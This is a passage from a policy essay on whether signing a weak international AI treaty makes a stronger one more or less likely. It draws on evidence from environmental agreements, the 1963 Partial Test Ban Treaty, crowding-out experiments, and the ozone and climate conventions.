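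The difference depends on lock-in. A and B end up with eight visits because members who join later cannot change the terms. With simple majority voting, C, D and E would reduce the number to six as soon as E joined, and the order of joining would not matter. So a small group of willing states needs lock-in to protect a strong treaty, although people fear the same lock-in when the first treaty is weak.

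The example leaves out free riding. It assumes that a state outside the treaty gets nothing from it, but if inspections make AI safer for everyone, C might stay out and benefit without being inspected. Downs recognises that it is hard to recruit members in the first place when outsiders share the benefit, and that governments often need to link that benefit to something they can withhold, such as trade. The members of an AI treaty could refuse to sell advanced chips to outsiders, if the countries that make them had joined.

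The European Union is the standard example of a group that started small. A few countries agreed on fairly deep economic cooperation in the 1950s, and by 2010 it had 27 members and powers over many other subjects. Downs suspects that integration would have gone much more slowly if France and Germany had first drawn Britain into an agreement weak enough not to worry it, then waited for discussion to change British minds. His claim can't be tested, but Britain did join in 1973, on terms that other countries had largely written.

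### Evidence from environmental agreements

Many scholars and diplomats have recommended the opposite approach. Downs, who studied it with Danish and Barsoom, calls its defenders transformationalists. They advise governments to include nearly every state from the start, keep the first commitments soft, require near unanimity for decisions and handle violations through discussion instead of punishment. They expect discussion inside the treaty to change what members want, leading them to choose deeper commitments later. Most of the proposed weak AI treaties would fit this description.

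Downs and his colleagues tested the approach on fifty environmental agreements that were in force and that the United States had signed. They gave each one a depth score, estimated from published accounts of how much members' behaviour had changed since the agreement was made. Fourteen had all the features that transformationalists recommend. Another seven had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then expanded.

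The typical broad, soft agreement changed behaviour significantly less than the typical one that started small. Nearly a third of the fourteen seemed to have achieved nothing. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members, which matters because a few similar countries can usually agree on more than a whole continent can. The seven agreements that started small also increased their membership by an average of 308 percent, enough to take a treaty from six members to about twenty-four. So strict terms and strong enforcement did not keep other states away, contrary to transformationalists' fears.

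Enforcement and depth also appear to go together in the same set of fifty agreements. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or referred only to non-binding arbitration, and another five were too vague to classify. Ten provided for specific sanctions, fines or domestic enforcement. The correlation between how strongly an agreement was enforced and how much it had changed behaviour was 0.74, where 1 is a perfect correlation. If depth and enforcement usually rise together, a weak AI treaty would probably need better enforcement before states accepted stricter limits.

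These findings are less damaging to the growth argument than they may seem. The samples of fourteen and seven agreements are small, and Downs calls the depth scores crude and says readers should be sceptical of the data. The seven agreements had both stronger enforcement and fewer initial members than the fourteen, so nobody can say how much of the gap came from the order in which states joined. Part of the gap may also be a selection effect, if governments chose soft terms for the problems they were least willing to act on.

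Most importantly, the study compares two ways of starting a treaty, while the dispute over lock-in is about whether to start one now or hold out for a stronger one. About two thirds of the broad, soft agreements achieved something, and the data don't show what holding out would have produced. They do suggest that a government choosing between a strict treaty with a few willing partners and a loose one with everybody should not assume that the loose one will eventually achieve as much.

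### Who would go first on AI

A government may not have the option of starting with a small, strict treaty. Downs warns that starting small works only if the first members gain substantially from cooperating among themselves. He doubts that they always will on human rights or security, where the states that refuse to join may be the ones that matter most. AI presents the same problem, because a strict treaty among countries with no leading AI companies would do little beyond giving them practice in inspecting data centres.

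The United States and China could be the founding members, much as in the draft by Scher and colleagues. But the founders in the sequential model are the states that most want strict rules, and these two countries have the most to lose from them. They would also need the political will that people holding out for a strong treaty are already waiting for.

A weak AI treaty is therefore a second-best start, and some forms have better prospects than others. A treaty that required governments to report their chips and large training runs could give them information they cannot get from newspapers, which would answer part of Downs's objection to the argument that weak treaties grow stronger. A treaty with optional inspections would let a few members accept inspectors early and others follow, as European states did with their human rights court. A joint declaration that AI should be safe would provide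 neither reporting nor inspections, and the history of treaties that grew stronger gives little reason to expect much to follow from it.

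## The case that weak terms reflect weak political will

The third view is that signing a weak treaty changes very little, because governments that come to want strong terms will agree on them whether or not they have already signed weak ones. If this view is right, campaigners would do better to try to change what governments want than to argue over whether to sign.

### The selection effect

Weak treaties could have a poor record of leading to strong ones even if they did no harm. Suppose that governments face 100 international problems and are willing to accept burdensome limits on 40 of them. They reach a strong treaty within twenty years on 70% of those 40 and on 10% of the other 60, whether or not they sign a weak one first. But they sign weak treaties more often on the problems where they are unwilling to accept burdensome limits, because this lets them look active while giving up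 little.

| | Weak treaty first | No weak treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Governments willing | 7 strong treaties from 10 problems | 21 from 30 |
| Governments unwilling | 5 from 50 | 1 from 10 |
| All problems | 12 from 60 (20%) | 22 from 40 (55%) |

The top two rows show that weak treaties had no effect on the chance of a strong one. The drop from 55% to 20% in the bottom row is entirely a selection effect, but someone who saw only that row would conclude that weak treaties caused it.

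Selection can also make weak treaties look better than they are. If the most reluctant governments sign nothing, the cases without a weak treaty will include many where a strong one was unlikely anyway, and weak treaties will seem to lead to strong ones. The states that signed the 1979 convention on air pollution may already have been more worried about acid rain than states that would have refused, so the convention's later growth is weaker evidence for starting small than it seems.

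Researchers could address this by comparing problems on which governments were equally willing to act, but they cannot observe willingness directly. If they infer it from the terms that governments signed, they assume that weak terms reflect weak will, which is what they are trying to test. Domestic laws, public spending or opinion polls from before the treaty would be better evidence.

### Easy treaties and good compliance

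A similar problem affects claims about how well treaties work. By the early 1990s several scholars had noticed that states usually comply with their treaties, even though few treaties punish violations. They concluded that enforcement matters little, and that states can resolve most violations by clarifying the rules and helping governments that lack money or expertise.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* that good compliance may show only that a treaty required little. They illustrate this with a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras in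 her district may have switched to easier pieces. States similarly choose their own treaty obligations, and they seldom spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break.

Downs and colleagues use a model to show that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two states each start with tariffs of 100%. Each would gain if both cut their tariffs, but would gain even more by cheating while the other kept its word. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% will hold if each state knows that the other would respond to a violation by suspending cooperation for two rounds. Even the threat to end cooperation forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. States that are unwilling or unable to punish one another will therefore settle for shallow agreements and mostly keep them.

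Some of the best-known arms agreements were shallow in this sense. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at what the United States and the Soviet Union already had or were building. The treaty from the second round would have let their nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70%. The later START agreement was much deeper, cutting the warheads it covered by about 40%, yet it had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues doubt that it is a real exception, because the Soviet political system that had built those arsenals no longer existed. This fits the view that strong terms follow a change in what governments want, although two decades of negotiating practice may have helped too.

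Downs and colleagues only partly support the view that the first treaty doesn't matter. Their article is about enforcement, and they don't test whether weak treaties delay strong ones. They also think a treaty's design makes a difference.

### Why members' incentives limit depth

The economist Scott Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* why governments may fail to write a strong treaty even when all of them would gain from one. No international authority can force a state to join a treaty or stay in it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must prefer staying to leaving.

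Suppose a limit on AI training would cost a state $10 billion a year in lost business, while leaving the treaty would cost it $6 billion a year, mostly because the remaining members would stop selling it chips. The state will leave, or never join. It will stay only if the limit costs it less than $6 billion a year. To get it to accept a stricter limit, negotiators have to make leaving more expensive or staying cheaper, and they can't do either by improving the treaty's wording.

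Barrett adds that a penalty large enough to keep states from leaving will also keep them from cheating, because the most a cheating member can credibly do is behave like a non-member. But large penalties usually hurt the states that impose them, so nobody believes the threat. Cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good, because those cases need the largest penalties. States can avoid the problem by negotiating a treaty so undemanding that everyone joins, but then they all do too little, and full membership hides that they are still free riding.

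The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, is Barrett's main example of negotiators mistakenly concentrating on targets and giving little thought to what would keep countries in the treaty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, calls the resulting limits too generous but thinks that tightening them would achieve nothing unless a new treaty also enforced participation and compliance. By this reasoning, lower thresholds alone would not make an AI treaty effective, whether members agreed on them later or negotiators held out for them from the start.

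A first treaty might change governments' incentives, though. A treaty that gave members access to one another's chips would give them more to lose by leaving, so they could sustain stricter limits later. A joint declaration would leave their incentives unchanged. How much a government loses by staying in also depends on what it believes. A government that thought superintelligence would kill its own citizens would lose little by promising not to build it.

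### Why a government might prefer a weak treaty

The explanations so far attribute weak terms to governments that don't want to do much or can't trust others to do it. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad, 2020) shows a different reason, which is that a government seeking re-election may prefer a weak treaty to either a strong treaty or no treaty.

Their model has a home country whose pollution harms a foreign country. The home country has two parties. Cleaning up is costly in everyone's eyes, but the green party minds the cost least, the brown party minds it most, and the median voter is in between. Events happen in three steps:

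1. The party in office negotiates a treaty with the foreign government. The treaty requires the home country to clean up and sets a sanction if it doesn't.
2. The home country holds an election.
3. The winner either complies or accepts the sanction, whichever it finds cheaper.

Suppose the green party puts the cost of cleaning up at 4, the median voter puts it at 6, and the brown party puts it at 8. These numbers are invented, but the logic is Battaglini and Harstad's.

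| Sanction | If the green party wins | If the brown party wins | Median voter prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | It complies, and the voter loses 6 | It complies, and the voter loses 6 | Neither |
| 7 | It complies, and the voter loses 6 | It refuses, and the voter loses 7 | Green |
| 5 | It complies, and the voter loses 6 | It refuses, and the voter loses 5 | Brown |
| 3 | It refuses, and the voter loses 3 | It refuses, and the voter loses 3 | Neither |

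A treaty with a sanction of 9 is strong, because either party would comply with it. Voters then have no reason to prefer one party over the other on this issue, just as they would have none without a treaty. A weak treaty gives them a reason, because only the green party would comply. A green government therefore wants a sanction just under 8, so that voters fear the sanction they would face if the brown party took office and refused to comply. A brown government wants one just over 4, so that voters would rather accept the sanction than clean up. Voters also care about other issues, so the treaty only changes each party's chance of winning. If holding office is valuable enough, that change is enough to make both kinds of government sign weak treaties. The foreign government agrees because the two sides can compensate each other as part of the deal.

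A "weak" treaty here is one that a later government may not comply with, and it can look very ambitious on paper. When negotiators also choose how large a cut to promise, the hope of re-election leads them to promise more than they otherwise would.

Battaglini and Harstad (2016) set out their evidence in an earlier working paper with the same title. At Kyoto, the American delegation expected resistance in the Senate and at first aimed only to return emissions to their 1990 level. After Vice President Al Gore took charge, it accepted a cut to 7% below that level. A senior official said that Gore, who was planning to run for president in 2000, expected climate policy to win votes. Gore lost, and the new administration dropped plans to ratify. In Canada, a Liberal government ratified the protocol and its Conservative successor withdrew.

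They also looked for the pattern in data on 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties that opened for signature between 1976 and 2001. Democracies were more likely to sign within five years, which fits the model but also fits the simpler idea that voters in democracies care more about the environment. They then used seven air pollution treaties and the carbon dioxide emissions of 143 countries from 1960 to 2011. Signing another treaty was associated with a smaller reduction in emissions in democracies than elsewhere, as the theory predicts, but only after they allowed for fixed differences between countries. Without that adjustment, the result reversed. They call the evidence preliminary, and it is hard to put much weight on a result that depends on one choice of method.

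The model also ends after one election and does not allow renegotiation, so it cannot show whether weak treaties delay strong ones, though it may explain why weak ones are common. It complicates the idea that weak terms reflect weak political will, because governments in the model sometimes sign a weak treaty when a strong one would be better for the median voter and the foreign country taken together. An American president might likewise sign a weak AI agreement that the opposing political party had promised to abandon, even though many voters would have accepted a stronger one. The Chinese government faces no competitive election, so electoral pressure could explain only the American side of a weak agreement between the two countries.

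### Governments that have yet to wake up

Governments' priorities on AI may change a lot in a short time. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that this makes early agreements almost pointless, because each time a government "wakes up" to what AI can do, its priorities change and it will reopen whatever it agreed before. Talks that begin with deepfakes and copyright may later have to cover weapons and national power.

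His example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as a technical law about product safety. Once AI was in the news, politicians began to see it as an issue of economic policy and security, and decisions moved up from ministry advisers to ministers and heads of government. These leaders had little reason to trust compromises that officials had reached with other priorities in mind. They revised the law's structure, and the law nearly failed.

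Leicht expects useful agreements to come after something has gone wrong, such as an AI-assisted attack, the spread of a dangerous system to a rogue state, or an arms race that its leaders can no longer afford. He compares this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which halted a battleship race once Britain was short of money and the United States had little need for more ships. Such agreements would be narrow, and leaders would settle them in a hurry. So he wants advocates to write short proposals now and keep them "in the drawer". Each should use the language of its policy area and have parts that governments can adopt separately. The US-China incident channel is about as narrow as he would predict, although he had thought the United States was uninterested in almost any AI agreement.

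Such a crisis could bring about what Oliver Guest, who has studied how the United States and China might agree to regulate AI training, calls a "risk awareness moment". After this point, concern about extreme risks from AI is so high among the relevant people that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. They might be senior officials in one country or the general public, and each group can have its moment at a different time or never. The moment need not follow a disaster, since concern could build slowly or advocates could bring the moment forward by raising the alarm.

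Guest thinks strict limits on training would need such a moment among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, which could then offer the other something in return for joining. But even if elites and the public in both countries were alarmed and advocates pushed hard, he put the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40%, and he expected an agreement to take years after that. Governments might distrust each other too much to accept inspections, or they might learn about AI's benefits along with its dangers and decide to take the risk.

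Some weak terms may reflect the difficulty of verification rather than weak political will. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because military and civilian AI are so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by seeing military and commercial secrets. A government might sincerely want limits and still refuse such inspections.

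### Where rules and texts made a difference

Trade disputes are a problem for the claim that will decides everything, which implies that new rules have no effect unless governments also change their minds. While the losing country could still veto a ruling under the GATT, members used sanctions only once, according to Downs and colleagues. The WTO's rules ended that veto, so a government that loses a case can no longer block the ruling, even if it is just as unwilling to comply as it would have been under the GATT.

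Governments gave up the veto in 1994 because they had come to want stronger enforcement, but that explains only why they adopted the new rule. The rule then restrained them in disputes where they would have preferred the old veto, and it kept doing so after some of them had stopped wanting stronger enforcement. A consensus rule adopted when political will is weak can presumably keep a treaty weak in the same way, even after governments come to want a stronger one.

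Rules on oil pollution show that the form of a duty also matters. From 1954, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but for more than two decades discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Downs and colleagues report that compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Governments may have cared more about oil pollution by 1978, but shipowners had as much reason as before to avoid the expense. They complied with the new rule because an inspector could see whether a ship had the tanks.

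Leicht acknowledges that waiting for political will is also dangerous, because governments in a crisis can write bad treaties. At Versailles in 1919, leaders who wanted to punish Germany pushed expert advice aside, and he blames the resulting treaty for decades of instability. A crisis also does not guarantee that an agreement will last. He considers the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme the best model for AI, because it was narrow and the United States, China and Russia supported it, but it collapsed. Downs and colleagues describe the Washington Naval Treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and also the one with the most violations, such as when Japan built warships far heavier than it had announced.

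Leicht advises preparing proposals before a crisis because he thinks tired leaders will use whatever text is available. This advice is hard to reconcile with the idea that terms simply follow from what governments want, since leaders would then reach the same terms without prepared proposals. A weak treaty that is already signed and in force would also be available to them, so it could shape the terms too.

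The third view also assumes that the treaty itself doesn't affect political will. If signing a weak treaty makes voters and officials more or less worried about AI, signing matters even when governments always get exactly the terms they want.

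## Whether a partial agreement reduces pressure for a full one

The best-known example of a treaty that may have weakened political will is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test nuclear weapons only underground, and many people hoped that a ban on underground tests would soon follow. Governments took another 33 years to agree on one, and for much of that time the American public paid little attention to nuclear weapons. People who want to hold out for a strong AI treaty can argue that the partial ban caused the loss of interest, and that the loss of interest caused the delay. The evidence for the first claim is better than for the second.

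### Why the ban was partial

Wind can carry radioactive dust, or fallout, a long way from an open-air nuclear test. American tests in 1954 spread it over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and brought illness and death to Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and in 1959 radioactive strontium began to show up in wheat and milk. The historian Paul Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, describes the campaign against testing that followed. Its main organisation, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), ran a newspaper advertisement in which the famous baby doctor Benjamin Spock frowned at a little girl above the words "Dr. Spock Is Worried". By late 1959, 77% of Americans wanted to continue a temporary halt in testing that the three nuclear powers had begun the year before.

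The three governments were negotiating over a complete ban, but they could not agree on how to verify it. An explosion in the open air is detectable from far away because its particles travel, but with the instruments of the time, a small underground explosion was hard to tell from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, while the Soviet government suspected that inspectors would spy. By 1963 the United States was insisting on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept three. Randall Forsberg, who later drafted the founding statement of the campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, wondered why they hadn't settled on five. But the two countries had also failed to agree on how the inspections would work, so their disagreement went beyond the number.

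That summer in Moscow, negotiators left out the disputed part, which was most underground testing. The treaty bans tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, along with any underground test that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. It provides for no inspections. In the preamble, the parties commit to seeking an end to all tests, but the binding duties cover only the tests that were easy to detect. To win support for the treaty from military leaders and the Senate, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of the underground tests it still allowed.

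### Testing after the treaty

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* gives the number of tests in each year.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |
| 1964 | 45 | 9 |
| 1965 | 38 | 14 |
| 1966 | 48 | 18 |
| 1967 | 42 | 17 |
| 1968 | 56 | 17 |

The United States carried out 183 tests in the five years before 1963 and 229 in the five years after. The Soviet total fell from 172 to 75, so the two countries together tested about 14% less. The comparison depends on which years are chosen, because the earlier period includes both the halt in testing and the rush that followed it. The counts also include explosions for civilian purposes, which NTI, an American nuclear security organisation, puts at 27 for the United States and 116 for the Soviet Union in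 total. Still, about two thirds of all American and Soviet tests took place after 1963, and both countries used them to develop new weapons.

The next step, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, was small. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground weapons tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but set no limit on the number of tests. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990. The United States carried out 24 tests in 1973 and 22 in 1975.

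In 1991 some parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty tried to amend it into a complete ban on nuclear tests. The treaty gave each of its three original parties a veto over amendments, and the United States opposed the change. Critics of weak treaties warn about this kind of veto, but the American government could just as easily have refused to join a new treaty.

A complete ban came only after the Cold War. Russia halted its tests in 1991 and the United States in 1992, talks began in 1994, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. By then verification was much easier. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes an international network of 300 stations that detect the waves and particles from explosions, and reports no known major failures. The treaty also allows on-site inspections, but only once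 it enters into force.

As of October 2025, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had not entered into force because it lacked ratification from nine states that must ratify it. They included the United States and China, which had signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which had not signed; and Russia, which had withdrawn its ratification in 2023. Yet no country except North Korea had tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and the Arms Control Association credits the treaty with helping to establish a strong norm against testing. Governments have mostly obeyed a complete ban that isn't legally in force, which is evidence against the idea that the earlier partial ban had permanently fixed what they would accept.

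### How far concern fell

Boyer cites several kinds of evidence that Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons. In 1959, 64% named war, especially nuclear war, as the nation's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16%, and the subject soon disappeared from the list of urgent problems. The number of magazine articles about nuclear weapons fell sharply after 1963. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conferences, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and it disbanded. In January 1964 the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* complained that the treaty, the end of the Cuban missile crisis and better relations with Moscow had let the public turn to other things. SANE carried on but shrank, and in 1969 it dropped "Nuclear" from its name.

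The poll figures are less informative than they look. The two polls were six years apart, and the crises over Berlin and Cuba, the treaty, and the escalation of the war in Vietnam all happened between them. Respondents also had to choose the top problem, so someone could be as frightened of nuclear war as before and name Vietnam instead. Surveys from the four decades after Hiroshima suggest that ordinary Americans' beliefs about nuclear war changed very little. Attention to nuclear war may therefore have fallen more after 1963 than fear of it or support for disarmament. A loss of attention can still matter, because governments can more easily ignore an opinion that nobody is campaigning for.

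The decline was also slower outside the United States. About 200,000 people in thirteen countries joined anti-nuclear marches in the spring of 1962, and half a million in twenty countries marched in 1964, after the treaty was in force. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* dates the start of the decline to the mid-1960s. Even in America, the break may have been less complete than it seemed. Boyer acknowledges that Lawrence Wittner, another historian of the peace movement, sees more continuity in these years than he does.

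### Relief, Vietnam and the end of visible fallout

The treaty was one of several things that could have reduced concern. The Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war in October 1962, and relations improved the following year. Boyer thinks the drop in fear was partly rational, since war had become less likely even though both sides kept building weapons. The treaty was part of this improvement, so nobody can cleanly separate the relief it brought from relief that the crisis was over.

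The Vietnam War is a better explanation for why concern about nuclear weapons stayed low than for why it fell. In a 1969 Gallup poll that asked people for the two or three most important problems facing the country, 63% mentioned Vietnam and 2% mentioned nuclear war. But the Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before the major escalation of February 1965. A few activists switched early, including a student group in Wisconsin that stopped campaigning on nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1963 to organise a rally about Vietnam. In Japan, the main cause, or at least the timing, was different. The movement there split in 1965 because critics thought the Communist Party was making it partisan, according to *The Power of Protest*.

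The treaty caused the end of visible fallout, although this is often given as another rival explanation for the decline in campaigning. Once American and Soviet tests moved underground, there were no more mushroom clouds to photograph and much less new contamination for parents to worry about. If people had campaigned mainly to keep fallout out of milk, they had got most of what they wanted and had no particular reason to continue.

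The halt in testing between 1958 and 1961 also stopped new American and Soviet fallout, but without a treaty. Concern stayed high during the halt. The 64% figure comes from 1959, when neither country tested, and thousands of people attended a SANE rally in New York in May 1960. This suggests that an end to testing does not calm people by itself, and that they may need to believe it will last. The comparison is rough, though, because fallout from earlier tests was still reaching food in 1959 and the two governments were on worse terms than in 1963.

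There is also some direct evidence that the treaty reassured people. Soon after it was announced, Students for a Democratic Society, which became the largest radical student organisation of the decade, published a manifesto that cited the treaty as evidence that the Kennedy administration wanted to avoid nuclear war. The manifesto directed activists towards other parts of American foreign policy. Its writers were politically engaged and knew what the treaty left out. Enthusiasm for civilian nuclear power and public acceptance of deterrence, which Boyer also offers as explanations, probably mattered too, but neither accounts for such a sudden change.

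The treaty probably did reduce the pressure for a complete ban, mostly by solving the part of the problem that people could see. An AI treaty might do the same if it dealt with deepfakes or fraud, which voters encounter, but left out large training runs, which they don't.

It is much less certain that continued pressure would have produced a complete ban. The talks on a complete ban failed over inspections when the campaign was near its height. Governments also did not ban all tests when the movement revived. Peace Magazine reports that activism resumed in the late 1970s as the Vietnam War ended, nuclear power plants raised new fears of radiation and the Cold War worsened. The United States still carried out between 16 and 18 tests every year from 1981 to 1985, and stopped only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The view that governments' own interests decide the terms fits this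 history at least as well as the view that the partial ban blocked a complete one.

### What the partial ban achieved

Bernard Feld, a physicist and arms-control specialist, called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster". Its defenders emphasise the environmental benefit. The three original parties stopped testing weapons in the open air, although France and China, which had not signed, continued for some years, and some underground tests leaked radioactive material. The United States and the Soviet Union had carried out 175 tests in 1962 alone. If they had held out for a complete ban and failed to get one, much of the later underground testing might have taken place in the atmosphere.

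The benefit to health did not depend on any later treaty, so a government could be right to sign the partial ban even if it thought that doing so would delay a complete one. Feld's judgement counts more heavily against the partial ban if its purpose was to slow the arms race, because underground testing let both countries keep designing better warheads.

Defenders also credit the partial ban with making the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 easier to reach. The partial ban showed that the American and Soviet governments could reach an agreement and keep it, and by 1975 it had 106 signatories, compared with 99 for the later treaty. The preambles to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the complete ban of 1996 both cite the 1963 promise to seek an end to all tests. In this case, the first treaty's ambition became the precedent, rather than its limits. But the order of events does not prove that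 one treaty led to another, since better relations between the two governments could have produced both.

Baker makes a more general case for starting small. He finds that all the strongest verification systems in nuclear arms control came after weaker ones, and he recommends building an incomplete system for AI that states could extend quickly once they had the political will. The partial test ban is a weak example of this because it avoided inspections, so neither side got any practice at them. A modest AI treaty that allowed a few inspections would follow Baker's advice better than one that covered only what governments could already observe from a distance.

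### Experiments on small and large measures

Researchers can't observe what would have happened in the 1960s without the treaty, but they can offer a small measure to some people and withhold it from others. Most of the relevant experiments are about climate policy. They test for crowding out, which happens when one action reduces interest in or support for another.

In six experiments published in 2019, participants imagined that they were policymakers. In most of the experiments, the large measure was a tax of $40 on each ton of carbon emissions, and the small one was a "nudge", a rule that would sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. In the first experiment, half the participants could adopt the tax or do nothing. The others could also adopt the nudge, alone or with the tax. Support for the tax was 70% in the first group and 55% in the second.

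Some later versions described the tax as more costly to households, and some asked everyone about both measures but changed the order. The table gives the share of participants who supported the tax.

| Comparison | Participants | Tax alone or first | Nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge available or not | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| The same, repeated | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| The same, tax described as costly | 399 | 46% | 38% |
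| Green nudge, tax described as costly | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Unrelated nudge about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Order of questions changed | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| The same, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Order changed again | 379 | 70% | 60% |

A related nudge lowered support for the tax every time, by 8 to 19 percentage points, although three of the drops were not statistically significant. The unrelated nudge had no effect, so participants were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. A version about pensions gave similar results. People who considered the tax first were just as willing to adopt the nudge, so the effect ran in only one direction.

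The last experiment tested two ways to remove the effect. Telling participants that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly brought support for the tax back to 72%. Telling them that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes brought it to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge, which stayed around 80%. People can apparently support both a small measure and a large one when told how little the small one will do.

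In *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), Seth Werfel tested whether people's own past efforts have a similar effect. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, many Japanese households saved electricity to prevent blackouts. About four years later, Werfel surveyed roughly 12,000 people in Japan. Half of them completed a checklist of energy-saving steps they had taken, and the rest did not see it. Those who completed it were about 13% less likely to support a higher tax on carbon emissions. Across all his surveys, with more than 14,000 participants in total, the effect was larger among people who had done more to save energy.

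Werfel thinks this happened because the checklist made people feel they had done enough. Stanford University's *Stanford graduate student finds that emphasizing individual solutions to big issues* (2017) adds that he gave the checklist to about 200 people who had earlier answered without it, and those who ticked the most boxes turned furthest against government action. A checklist with only one easy action had no significant effect. He also tested whether people opposed the tax because they felt morally good about themselves, but the results were inconclusive. Both groups had lived through the same campaign, so the experiment changed only what people were thinking about when they answered. It doesn't show that saving energy had made the Japanese public oppose a carbon tax.

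Other studies have also found crowding out, including a 2022 experiment on farming, *Priming for individual energy efficiency action crowds out support*. But the effect is far from universal. Raimi's 2021 review, *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, concludes that it is often small and that careful communication can prevent it. People who agree to one environmental action are often more willing to take another that seems similar. Asking people to save energy for the environment can raise support for climate policy, while asking them to do so to save money can lower it or leave it unchanged. In research on geoengineering, the deliberate manipulation of the climate, crowding out also shrank or disappeared once people learned that geoengineering could not solve climate change alone. Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political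 Will for Bigger Actions* also mentions studies in which people who saved energy became more likely to recycle or share rides.

### From voters to negotiators

Of these participants, the public policy school graduates most resemble treaty negotiators. More than half of them had held jobs that influenced policy, and in that group the nudge reduced support for the larger measure on both climate and pensions, so expertise does not seem to prevent crowding out. But they made their choices alone, in a few minutes, and their answers had no consequences. Treaty negotiators have colleagues to correct their mistakes and instructions from their governments, and the other side's concessions matter more than their own enthusiasm.

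The effect might still reach negotiators through ministers, who respond to voters. It matters more if it turns a majority into a minority, as a drop from 61% to 43% does, than if most people still support the policy, as after a drop from 70% to 60%. The experiments also measured support among people who had just read about both policies, whereas Boyer's polls measured which problems people thought of unprompted. If a weak AI treaty made voters forget about AI, a survey might still show high support for strict limits, even though that support put no pressure on anyone.

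Crowding out could also be weaker for a treaty than for a nudge. Some voters oppose limits on AI because they expect other countries to go on without any. If other countries complied with a weak treaty, these voters might be more willing to accept a strong one. An experiment about household electricity can't test this, but survey experiments in Japan found that other countries' carbon taxes affect public support for a carbon tax at home.

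The experiments point to a simple way for governments to limit the damage, which is to say plainly how little a first treaty does. But leaders have a reason not to, because they get more credit for a historic breakthrough than for a modest beginning. Calling the treaty a first step, as Raimi's advice would suggest doing, may also not be enough. The 1963 treaty's own preamble aimed at a complete ban, and most of the public welcomed the treaty as the start of a process that would end the nuclear threat. That expectation may even have reduced pressure for a complete ban, since people who believe the next step is coming have less reason to demand it. In the experiments, support recovered when people were given more specific information about how much of the problem the small measure would leave. For the American and Chinese incident channel, that would mean telling voters that it places no limit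 on what either country's companies may build.

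## Whether first terms persist in the climate and ozone treaties

Governments' first treaties on ozone depletion and climate change were both framework conventions with no binding cuts. Governments have since ended almost all production of the ozone-depleting chemicals they first set out to limit, while greenhouse gas emissions remain near their record level. If weak first terms tend to persist, they should have persisted in both cases.

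The ozone and climate conventions both lacked binding cuts, but later agreements added them. Governments signed the ozone convention in Vienna in March 1985 and agreed on cuts in Montreal in September 1987, two and a half years later. They adopted the climate convention in May 1992 and agreed on cuts in Kyoto in December 1997, five and a half years later. In the climate treaties, however, an early decision about which countries the cuts would apply to did last.

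### Two lists of countries

Annex I of the climate convention (United Nations 1992) lists the developed countries, along with Russia and other formerly communist states. These countries had to adopt climate policies and report on them, with the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. This was only an aim, so a country that missed it broke no rule. The richer Annex I countries, listed in Annex II, also had to help pay for developing countries' efforts. Countries outside Annex I had general duties, such as counting their emissions.

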